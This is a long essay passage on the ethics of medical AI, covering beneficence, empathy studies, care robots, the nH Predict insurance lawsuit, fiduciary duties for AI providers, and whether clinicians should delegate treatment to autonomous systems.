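In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant defined beneficence as making other people's happiness one's own end. This definition is more useful here because it doesn't depend on warm feelings. The tired nurse can meet it while feeling nothing, provided she gives the morphine because her patient is in pain. The machine also has a target, perhaps a low pain score, but its engineers chose that target and could replace it with a shorter hospital stay. Kant thought an end had to be freely adopted, so the machine isn't beneficent by his definition.

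By a less demanding test, a machine would count as beneficent if it reliably adjusted what it does to serve the patient's good, and did so for the sake of that good rather than as a means to something else. A machine that lowers pain scores would still fail if it ignored everything the scores leave out, but one that took those things into account might pass even if it had no inner life.

The strongest practical reason to care about motive is that it predicts how a nurse or a machine will act when circumstances change. If a patient says her pain is under control but is crying because her husband died on the same ward, a devoted nurse will probably stay and talk, while a machine built to control pain may record a good pain score. But engineers can test a machine in thousands of unusual cases, which no hospital does with nurses, and a kind motive doesn't guarantee good judgement.

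### Attention as part of what a patient is owed

Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person can write something grammatical by luck or at someone else's prompting, without being a grammarian. An act can also be what a kind person would do without being done as a kind person does it. Care ethicists add that this difference matters for the patient. Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) lists four elements of good care: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the other person receives it. A machine that relieves a patient's pain as quickly as a caring person would is competent, but if attentiveness requires somebody to notice the patient, she has not received it.

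*Why care resists coding* describes care as an embodied, emotional practice that rests on mutual vulnerability. It objects mainly to AI that replaces people in dealing with patients, and accepts AI that assists clinicians who remain answerable for what they say and decide. An article in Stuff (2024) puts the objection more strongly, arguing that if nobody needs to really listen to a patient, we are treating her as an object.

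Whether the second woman has lost anything depends partly on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would say she has lost nothing if she felt the same as the first woman. A desire theorist would ask whether she wanted somebody there, and at three in the morning she may have wanted only to sleep. Some patients would prefer a machine for washing or help with the toilet because it spares them embarrassment.

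The care view is therefore more convincing about a whole course of treatment than about each dose. A woman who spends a week in hospital without anyone noticing that she is frightened has a real complaint, even if every treatment was correct. But that doesn't mean someone must be attentive every time she needs morphine.

### The argument that AI cannot empathise

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They distinguish cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) from emotional empathy (resonating with it) and motivational empathy (being moved to help). They accept that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy, but worry that a machine with no other kind of empathy would resemble a psychopath, since psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy too.

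Their case for emotional empathy is partly medical. Patients often hint at a worry before they state it, for instance by anxiously saying that a headache keeps coming back, and they tell the rest only if the doctor seems to grasp its importance. Patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations, and they are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor. They tend to trust doctors who seem genuinely worried when they hear something worrying. Cancer patients also cope better with a diagnosis if they felt the doctor empathised with them.

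Montemayor and colleagues argue that machines can't empathise. They start from Wittgenstein's observation that when you are sad, you don't work it out from the way your head is hanging. They say that empathy with a friend is similarly direct. Your emotions respond to hers and direct your attention to what matters to her, without your comparing her expression with your own and inferring what she must feel. A machine, they argue, can only make inferences, so it produces an imitation of empathy, which they call empathy*. They add that a machine can help only by accident, because it has no intention of helping.

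That last step is weak. An insulin pump has no intentions either, but it doesn't lower glucose by accident. People designed and tested it to do that. The same could be true of a chatbot that comforts people.

To avoid relying on mysterious inner feelings, Montemayor and colleagues also make a concession that weakens their case considerably. They say that the person giving empathy needs no special conscious states, and that the clinical benefits require the patient to *feel* empathised with. If so, a machine that reliably gave patients that feeling might bring the same benefits. They could reply that only real attention produces the feeling for long, but their objection would then rest on a testable prediction rather than on principle.

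The answer also depends on how empathy is defined. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines it as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do. Even on this definition, a chatbot shouldn't tell a patient that it shares her sorrow. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* points out that such a statement is untrue.

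### Studies of perceived empathy

In written exchanges, people usually rate AI's replies as more empathic than clinicians'. The newest review, by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found ten studies published up to March 2025. Six compared replies from AI and physicians directly, and AI scored significantly higher in five. The reviewers could pool four studies, with 2,604 evaluations in all. They report a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the ratings:

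$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}.$$

The result, $d$, was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.60. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply has about a 76% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human one. This chance is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In an earlier review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) pooled more studies, 13 in all, and found a similar effect of 0.87, or a 73% chance. They estimate that this equals about two points on a ten-point scale. Two studies, both about dermatology, favoured the humans.

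The best-known study shows why these numbers should be interpreted cautiously. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took medical questions and physicians' answers from Reddit and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Health professionals judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. (Richter and colleagues call this an odds ratio of about 9.8, but that is the ratio of the percentages. The odds ratio is about 17.) The physicians were unpaid volunteers answering strangers, so they had little reason to write more than a few lines, and length affects ratings. In a study of breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than clinicians' answers, but its brief ones were not significantly different.

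In all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters were observers, such as clinicians, students or other patients, and never the person who needed the help. They judged only text, without the tone of voice or touch that a nurse can offer. Fourteen studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. The other used a validated questionnaire and found a very small difference, 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50.

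Most raters also didn't know which replies came from AI. Howcroft and colleagues cite an experiment on an emotional-support service in which users at first rated AI-assisted messages more highly, but the advantage disappeared once they learned that AI had helped write them. The models tested were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now out of date. Newer models probably write at least as well, so the main uncertainty is how patients respond when they know they are talking to a machine.

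### Whether feeling understood helps

These studies don't establish that AI's empathic replies make anyone healthier. Richter and colleagues found no randomised trials and no study that directly measured long-term trust. Much of the evidence that empathy helps comes from patients of human doctors, and doctors who seem empathic may also be better at other things. Researchers could test the effect by giving informed patients the same AI advice in either warm or plain language, then checking months later who had followed it and how healthy they were.

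There is some reason to think a machine without care can be beneficent. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, asks whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, leaving aside whether it really empathises. AI doesn't tire, and the paper cites research in which people disclosed more to a virtual agent because they were less afraid of being judged, and felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. This research complicates the claim that patients open up only to a doctor who resonates with them. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, one participant didn't want to tell a human doctor certain things for fear of judgement, while another found it hard to speak about certain topics because of past trauma.

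But Inzlicht and colleagues also suggest that people may feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them in particular. A machine's sympathy takes no effort, and everyone can have as much of it as they like. People who get used to it might also find their friends' more limited sympathy disappointing.

How much a machine's lack of care matters depends on the task. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes assistance, where competent help may be enough, from psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling truly cared for seems to affect the outcome. The woman who needed morphine is closer to the first case, though she would be closer to the second if her surgeon had found cancer.

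### Robots in aged care

A patient who feels cared for by a machine that doesn't care may be mistaken about something important. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) made this the centre of their case against robot companions for older people in *In the hands of machines?*. They argued that robots can't care because they don't share human frailty. A friend's tears are an appropriate response to suffering partly because she can suffer and die too. On their view, anyone who feels loved by a robot is deluded. As in Nozick's experience machine argument, the delusion harms her because most people want to have friends, not just to believe that they have them.

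They concluded that it is unethical to intend such a deception, even to make someone happier. Sparrow (2015) returned to the subject in *Robots in aged care*, imagining a future in which robots provide all the care. He argued that this future is a dystopia if we look at the objective elements of welfare instead of happiness.

Hedonists will reject the argument, but there are better replies that don't assume hedonism. One is that enjoying a robot's company need not involve any false belief. Inzlicht and colleagues compare it to becoming absorbed in a television character we know is fictional. Sparrow and Sparrow considered people who are amused by a robot without being fooled, and thought the benefit would be small and brief, like that of an interesting view from the window. They added in 2006 that no robot held a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Chatbots have since made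 that claim outdated, as some users talk to them every day for months while knowing what they are.

People simulate concern too. A nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift may smile at a patient she finds tiresome, and most of us would call this professionalism. The difference is that the patient is right to think the nurse could come to care about him.

Dementia is the hardest case because the patient may be unable to remember what the robot is. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) notes that human carers often need white lies and misdirection, and asks whether robots should use them too. If a widow asks every evening when her husband will be home, telling her each time that he is dead seems cruel, whether a person or a robot does it. But lying to spare her fresh grief is easier to defend than permanently pretending that a machine loves her. Montemayor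 and colleagues would rather reduce loneliness in other ways, such as supervised visits from real pets or technology that connects people with each other.

Sparrow and Sparrow's economic argument may be stronger than their argument about deception. Staff made up 75–80% of the operating costs of Australian homes for people with high care needs, so managers would be tempted to use robots to replace staff rather than to help them. For some residents, the person who cleans the room provides much of the day's conversation. Replacing that person with a robot vacuum cleaner could leave a resident lonelier without deceiving anyone.

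They propose asking older people themselves, after giving them time, information and access to experts on both sides. The alternatives must include shorter visits from human carers, or more money for care, because a choice between a robot and nobody would be rigged. This is a sensible test for a public programme. But a lonely woman whose council has already cut her visits may actually face that choice, and it would be harsh to refuse her the robot because she deserves better.

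### Whose interests the machine serves

A patient who doesn't mind whether the machine feels anything still has reason to ask whose interests it serves, because it pursues whatever target its owner sets. A nurse also has an employer, but she has a professional duty to put her patient first and can refuse an instruction that would hurt him.

The best-known dispute about this concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care he should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

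His estate and other families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin reported at the time, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The families allege that UnitedHealth used a flawed algorithm to cut off needed care, knowing that few patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to the care a patient may need.

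By late September 2026, no court had decided whether the allegations were true. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The contract claim concerns whether UnitedHealth kept a promise that clinical staff would make the decisions, so the families might win without proving that the algorithm was inaccurate. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information.

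The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is misleading because the figure covers only denials that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and roughly two reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 998 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Potter reports that more than 80% of appealed denials were overturned across all private Medicare plans in 2023, so a high reversal rate isn't unique to this algorithm.

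A target reported from naviHealth's internal documents is more relevant to loyalty. In 2023 the company wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If this applied to each patient, the margin on a 19-day stay would be less than five hours. A nurse would check whether Mr Lokken could walk. Even a very accurate prediction of how long similar patients stay can't justify such a narrow margin, because some of them will need longer.

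Insurers have a legitimate reason to limit spending, since other members pay for wasted care. But how to weigh one patient's recovery against the budget is a question of justice, and a company shouldn't present its answer as an estimate of what the patient needs.

### Duties of loyalty for AI providers

One proposal is to require the companies behind AI systems to be loyal, since the systems can't be. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would make developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries, meaning that the law would require them to put the user's interests ahead of their own, as it does with lawyers. The duty can't fall on the software, which is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. They would start with sectors such as health care and finance, and impose four obligations:

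- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- not to steer users towards the company's own products or partners against their interests
- to use data from the interaction only for the user's task, unless she gives informed consent to something else
- to obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

Under these rules, if a drug company paid Doctronic for renewals of its blood-pressure tablet, Doctronic would have to tell the woman and could not let the payment affect her treatment. A therapy chatbot that kept a lonely man talking to raise its usage figures would plausibly breach the duty too, although the company could argue that he wanted to talk.

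Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, recalls that Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed more than a decade ago to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but that the proposal never took hold in law. More recently, Ian Ayres and Balkin have described AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" that should be governed by objective standards of conduct. Such standards are close to Ross's view of beneficence. A court would ask whether the system's conduct served the patient, and would not need to establish what, if anything, the system intended.

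Breaches would be hard to detect, because a patient seldom sees the options an agent rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore don't want to rely on private lawsuits, and recommend that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have providers register with the commission and prohibit agents from benefiting at the user's expense, but in August 2026 it was still a discussion draft.

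The proposed duty would also not cover cases like Mr Lokken's. It applies only when an agent acts for a user who has delegated a task to it, and he delegated nothing to nH Predict. Its user was the insurer, whose interests it may have served very well. Patients in his position need a different protection, which federal rules for private Medicare plans already partly provide. Since 2024 those plans have had to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, so they cannot stop paying for care on the basis of an algorithm's prediction alone.

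## Whether clinicians should delegate treatment to machines

The families suing UnitedHealth complain that an algorithm had too much influence over patients' care. Some doctors now think that patients will soon suffer because algorithms have too little. Their argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Clinicians must do what benefits their patients.
2. For some treatment task, a machine benefits patients more than a clinician does.
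3. So clinicians must use the machine for that task.
4. If a clinician's involvement makes the machine's results worse, she must stand aside.

Only the last step leads to delegation, because a doctor can use a machine's advice and still decide for herself.

In August 2026, former White House health policy adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others defended a version of this argument in the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They hold that AI already matches or beats physicians at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They think AI alone is likely to do these tasks better than physicians using AI, and that doctors who correct its errors will probably make the results worse. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue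 their role in the age of AI* that they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work, perhaps much of it, by 2030. Khosla has a financial stake because he invests in AI companies, but the argument still deserves an answer.

### Whether clinicians must do what benefits patients

The first premise extends a duty that clinicians already have. A surgeon who gets poor results with a rare operation should refer her patient to a colleague who gets good ones, even if she wants the practice. It is hard to see why this duty would disappear if a machine got the better results.

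But beneficence is a prima facie duty, so other duties can override it. A competent patient may refuse the machine, and a health service may decide that a slight improvement isn't worth ten times the price. The premise also concerns the patient's good as a whole, so a doctor doesn't have to use the machine just because more patients survive with it.

### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

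Even if a machine outperforms unaided clinicians, they do not yet have a reason to delegate treatment to it, because clinicians and the machine together might do even better. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues compared GPT-4 alone with physicians working with and without it. They gave written cases to 50 US physicians and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 along with their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, yet access to it barely improved the physicians' scores.

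The results were different for treatment decisions. In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases about what to do next for a patient. Using GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by about 6.5 percentage points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. In the NOHARM study, however, physicians did worse than the leading models.

Newer studies have moved closer to real patients. In April 2026 Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* on five experiments with difficult cases, followed by a comparison of second opinions on randomly selected emergency patients. Two attending physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from AI, and favoured the AI's (Fortune, 2026). But Medical Brief quotes a warning that the study doesn't show AI is safe for routine use. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares such studies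 to licensing exams, which isolate complex reasoning but don't cover the breadth of a doctor's work.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Current models would probably score higher on the same cases, but those scores don't measure whether patients recover faster.

There is also evidence from outside medicine that adding a person can worsen a good machine's results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better.

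Some arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose a machine's advice is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. A doctor who reviews it catches a share $c$ of the errors but also rejects a share $r$ of the good advice. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

$$ec > (1-e)\,r.$$

If the machine is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the clinician catches 60% of its errors, she prevents 3. If she also rejects 5% of the 95 good recommendations, she adds 4.75, and her patients end up with 6.75 errors instead of 5. It gets harder for her to help as the machine improves. If it were wrong in only 1 case out of 100 and she still caught 60% of its errors, she would add more errors than she prevented by rejecting more than about 0.6% of its good recommendations.

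However, some errors are more serious than others. If the three errors a doctor prevents would have killed someone and the ones she adds lead only to a needless blood test, her review is well worth having. A hospital could therefore let doctors block a machine's dangerous decisions without asking them to adjust the harmless ones.

### The trials in Kenya

The best evidence on whether AI advice makes patients healthier comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, treat the patients. A tool called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o during the studies, checks their notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to read a red alert before continuing, but they make every decision themselves.

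*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool, or one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the model, and others work for Penda.

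Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 of the clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen by officers with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen by officers without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

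The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. For example, one clinic treated 585 patients without AI and only 90 with it. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment and might still be due to chance is weak support for a duty to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with the effect somewhere between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

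In the trial, reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the AI tool. But deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. Detecting a modest difference in them would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Independent reviewers didn't attribute any of these events to the tool. It cost about four US cents per patient.

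Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and thought the AI's advice was mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The officers followed it fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified. This supports Emanuel and Khosla's suspicion that people fail to use good advice. But no patients in the trial got advice from the AI alone, so we don't know whether they would have done better without the officers, and many people with coughs and fevers recover whatever anyone advises.

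In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, Ranji uses the Kenyan trial to argue against the *JAMA* essay. Hospitals have spent decades learning that better scores for the process of care don't always mean healthier patients, and most studies in which AI beats physicians measure process. The objection seems right, but it is also a problem for doctors who defend their role by pointing to their thoroughness.

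The second premise is therefore well supported for insulin dosing, where trials measured the results of the machine's own decisions. It is plausible but unproved for general clinical work.

### When the alternative is no care

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich countries. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* adds that frontline staff there often have only brief training and no experienced colleague to ask. Even a machine that would be a poor substitute for a specialist may be much better than the care these patients get now.

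Suppose 100 children in a remote district get pneumonia. In this invented example, 2% die if a doctor treats them, 4% die if a machine chooses the antibiotic and a village health worker gives it, and 10% die without treatment. The district's one doctor can see 30 of the children. Without the machine, about 7.6 children die. If the machine treats the 70 whom the doctor can't reach, the number falls to 3.4. If it also replaces the doctor, the number rises to 4. The shortage is therefore a strong reason to delegate treatment, but only for the 70 children the doctor can't reach.

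A government might still use a cheap machine as an excuse not to train a second doctor. The physician Robert Wachter predicts that AI-only care will become medicine's "economy class", while patients who can pay will see doctors aided by AI. If Emanuel and Khosla are right about AI alone, patients with AI-only care would eventually get better care than those who pay to see a doctor.

Getting people to a clinic isn't enough either. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. So whether a machine improves treatment matters even where patients can already see someone. The benefit may be smaller in richer countries, where care is already better, but the trial team says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary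 care trial* that researchers still need to find out whether it is.

### Who answers for the harm

If an unsupervised machine gives the 82-year-old a fatal dose, everyone involved may have an excuse. The engineers couldn't have predicted that dose, his doctor never saw it, and the hospital bought an approved product. Critics of delegation conclude that nobody could fairly be held responsible for his death.

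People can, however, agree in advance on who will compensate patients and who will explain what happened. With an insulin pump, it makes sense for the manufacturer to answer for defects, the doctor for the settings, and the clinic for teaching the patient to use it. The law is less ready for machines with broader tasks. As epocrates points out in its summary of the *JAMA* essay, liability rules and regulations are still based on the assumption that a human supervises care, and insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician.

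Responsibility includes explanation as well as compensation, because the man's family may want to know why he got that dose. The hospital might be able to explain why it uses the machine, perhaps because fewer patients die, but not why the machine chose that dose, which would be a real loss. But doctors can't always explain their mistakes either, and the family might learn more from a complete record of the data and doses than from a doctor's memory.

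Requiring a doctor to sign a machine's treatment orders doesn't necessarily protect the patient. A doctor with too many orders to review offers little protection, but the family can still blame her if the treatment goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

### Trust and the wish for a human

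The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from relying on them. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his habits, but if he had slept in, he would have disappointed them, not betrayed them. Joshua Hatherley has argued that patients can rely on medical AI but can't trust it in this sense, so replacing doctors with it would remove trust from medicine.

This may be true of the machine but not of the treatment. The teacher relies on her insulin pump, but she trusts the doctor who recommended it and expects its manufacturer to warn her about faults. Someone who finds a treatment app online may have no such people to trust. Delegating treatment to a machine requires identifiable people who are responsible for it and deserve the patient's trust.

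In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) doubted the optimists' hope that machines will leave doctors more time for each patient, because hospitals can count the patients they treat more easily than they can measure the attention each one gets. Managers are therefore likely to use any time saved to treat more people. A hospital that justifies delegation by promising longer conversations should have to reserve the time for them.

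Many patients want a human to treat them. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He is probably right about most people at present, and a competent patient should be free to choose a doctor even if the doctor's results are slightly worse. But one patient's preference for a doctor is no reason to deny the machine to another, who might prefer it to a six-hour wait. Preferences may also change once patients see how each option performs.

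### Averages and exceptions

A machine can be better than a clinician on average and still be wrong about a particular patient. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

Doctors notice things that a machine has no record of, but they also treat patients on the basis of averages, taken from trials or from the patients they remember. What they notice is a reason not to delegate treatment only if they can recognise exceptions better than the machine can, and Meehl and his colleagues found that people tend to see too many exceptions. A hospital could test this by having its doctors record how they would have changed the machine's decisions, without changing them, in cases where either choice was safe. It could then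 see whose judgement fitted the results better.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who delegate a task may become less skilled at it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

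The doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to having help, but the study can't establish this. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it in the first period, so something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

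Losing a skill isn't always bad. The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare* quotes the physician Dhruv Khullar, who says that doctors were probably once better at listening to heart murmurs, and that few people regret the change now that scans do the job. But he adds that language models have diagnosed better than doctors only when working from information that doctors had collected and organised, which takes many of the same skills as diagnosis. Doctors also need their skills when the machine breaks down, or when they have to judge whether it is making mistakes.

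Emanuel and Khosla expect the gap between AI and physicians to widen, partly because AI will erode physicians' skills. This is an odd reason to delegate, since part of AI's advantage would come from making doctors worse. A fair comparison would be between AI and doctors who had kept up their skills.

Hospitals could schedule regular sessions without AI to keep doctors in practice, but if the AI is better, the patients in those sessions would get worse care. Doctors could avoid this by practising on simulators and recorded cases, although that may not preserve every skill.

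### When the clinician disagrees with the machine

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses an invented case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. Untreated clots can kill, but blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor when a clot is this small. An AI system called PE-TER, which generally performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full course of blood thinners. Dr Parker would rather watch the patient closely without treating the clot.

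Pozzi and colleagues reject the usual rules for settling disagreements between a doctor and a machine. If Dr Parker always deferred to PE-TER, she would have to ignore the patient's apparent stability and bad experiences with blood thinners. If she always overruled it, there would be little point in having it. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed that the doctor should ask a second doctor, but this takes time and may produce a third opinion.

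Pozzi and colleagues would instead have Dr Parker find out why she and PE-TER disagree. PE-TER may have been given only the scan, or it may have the same evidence and give the history of bleeding less weight. Its advice may also reflect caution about the clot, while Dr Parker is cautious about the bleeding. After considering this, she might settle on a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues also warn that a doctor and a machine can agree and both be wrong, and that agreement may stop the doctor from checking.

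This is good advice for a doctor with time to think, but it helps less when she has only five minutes. Without a default, she may also follow the machine when its recommendation matches what she already wanted to do and find reasons to ignore it when it doesn't. A compromise is not necessarily safer, since a short course of treatment might cause a bleed and still leave the clot undertreated.

Kempt and Nagel's rule also has more in its favour than Pozzi and colleagues allow. Suppose one of two treatments is right, the machine chooses correctly 90% of the time, doctors do so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the machine and Dr Parker disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

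$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%.$$

If a second doctor independently agrees with her, it falls to 36%. A single phone call can therefore change which choice is more likely to be right. In practice the effect is smaller, because doctors with similar training make similar mistakes. If the disagreement is about how much risk of bleeding is worth accepting, Dr Parker should ask the patient rather than another doctor.

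To combine these ideas, Dr Parker should first enter anything PE-TER doesn't know and see whether its advice changes. If the remaining difference concerns values, she should put it to the patient. If she is still unsure, she can choose whichever option is easier to reverse while she calls a colleague. As long as the patient is stable and staff are watching closely, that probably means waiting, because she can still start a blood thinner an hour later but can't undo a major bleed.

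When treatment is fully delegated to a machine, there is no doctor, such as Dr Parker, to disagree with its decisions. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand which cases it must hand over to a doctor, including those in which the patient objects.

### Telling patients and benefiting them

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that a hospital can't make up for missing evidence about a machine by telling patients about it and asking them to sign a form. Whether the machine is safe, effective and fair is a matter of beneficence and justice, and a patient's consent doesn't correct its faults.

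They distinguish choices that depend on a patient's values from features of the hospital that affect everyone. Someone who needs an appointment with a therapist can reasonably choose whether to let a chatbot ask the screening questions. But patients generally can't opt out of software that warns staff about sepsis, and they have no way to judge its accuracy. Asking them to consent to an unreliable sepsis alarm makes no more sense than asking them to consent to poorly sterilised instruments.

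When patients consent to unproven treatments in clinical trials, an ethics committee has reviewed the risks, and researchers measure whether the treatment works and can stop if it doesn't. Patients have none of these protections when a hospital deploys an untested machine as ordinary care and mentions it deep in a consent form.

Disclosure is still necessary when there is evidence of benefit, because a patient who would rather have a doctor can't ask for one if nobody has told her that a machine is making the decision.

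### Conditions for delegation

Most proposals for delegation combine several safeguards. The table uses the example of a machine that adjusts a patient's blood thinner at home based on finger-prick tests. It lists what each safeguard might require and the problem it would leave unsolved.

| Condition | What it might require | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | One drug, a maximum dose, and no patients with recent bleeding | A narrow machine can still be useless |
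| Evidence of benefit | A trial that counts strokes and serious bleeds | Trials can miss rare harms |
| Right to a human | A doctor on request, without a long wait | Confused patients may not ask |
| Monitoring | Follow-up of every patient, and new tests after each software update | Somebody has to act on the results |
| Power to suspend | A named person who can stop the machine the same day | Patients then need another source of care |

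Liu and Liu propose recording a machine's permissions in a written scope of practice, much as hospitals do for staff. A separate "safety case" would link those permissions to evidence from the place where the machine works and list the risks that remain. If the conditions for the permissions no longer held, the hospital would withhold particular actions, return the machine to a lower level of autonomy or suspend it. They think many machines should go on giving advice or preparing orders for approval, and they don't treat full autonomy as the goal.

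Other conditions for delegating treatment can't replace evidence that the machine benefits patients. A narrow scope and the power to suspend the machine limit the harm it can do if it is bad, but they don't make it beneficial. The power to suspend is also less useful if the hospital has let its doctors' skills decline or dismissed the staff who used to do the work, because switching off the machine would then leave patients without treatment. A hospital that delegates therefore has to keep paying for some backup capacity.

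In 2026 the AMA mostly favoured keeping physicians in charge. In June its House of Delegates adopted policies saying that AI should assist rather than make decisions autonomously, and that physicians should oversee it whenever it contributes to patient care. The AMA also wants regular audits of the AI tools that insurers use to review care, including after significant model changes. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026), published in August, accepts that individual tasks will change but says physicians should remain responsible for clinical judgement and keep enough independent expertise to exercise it. In October, Bruce (2026) reported for Becker's Hospital Review that the association's new framework for AI agents would require evidence before giving them clinical authority.

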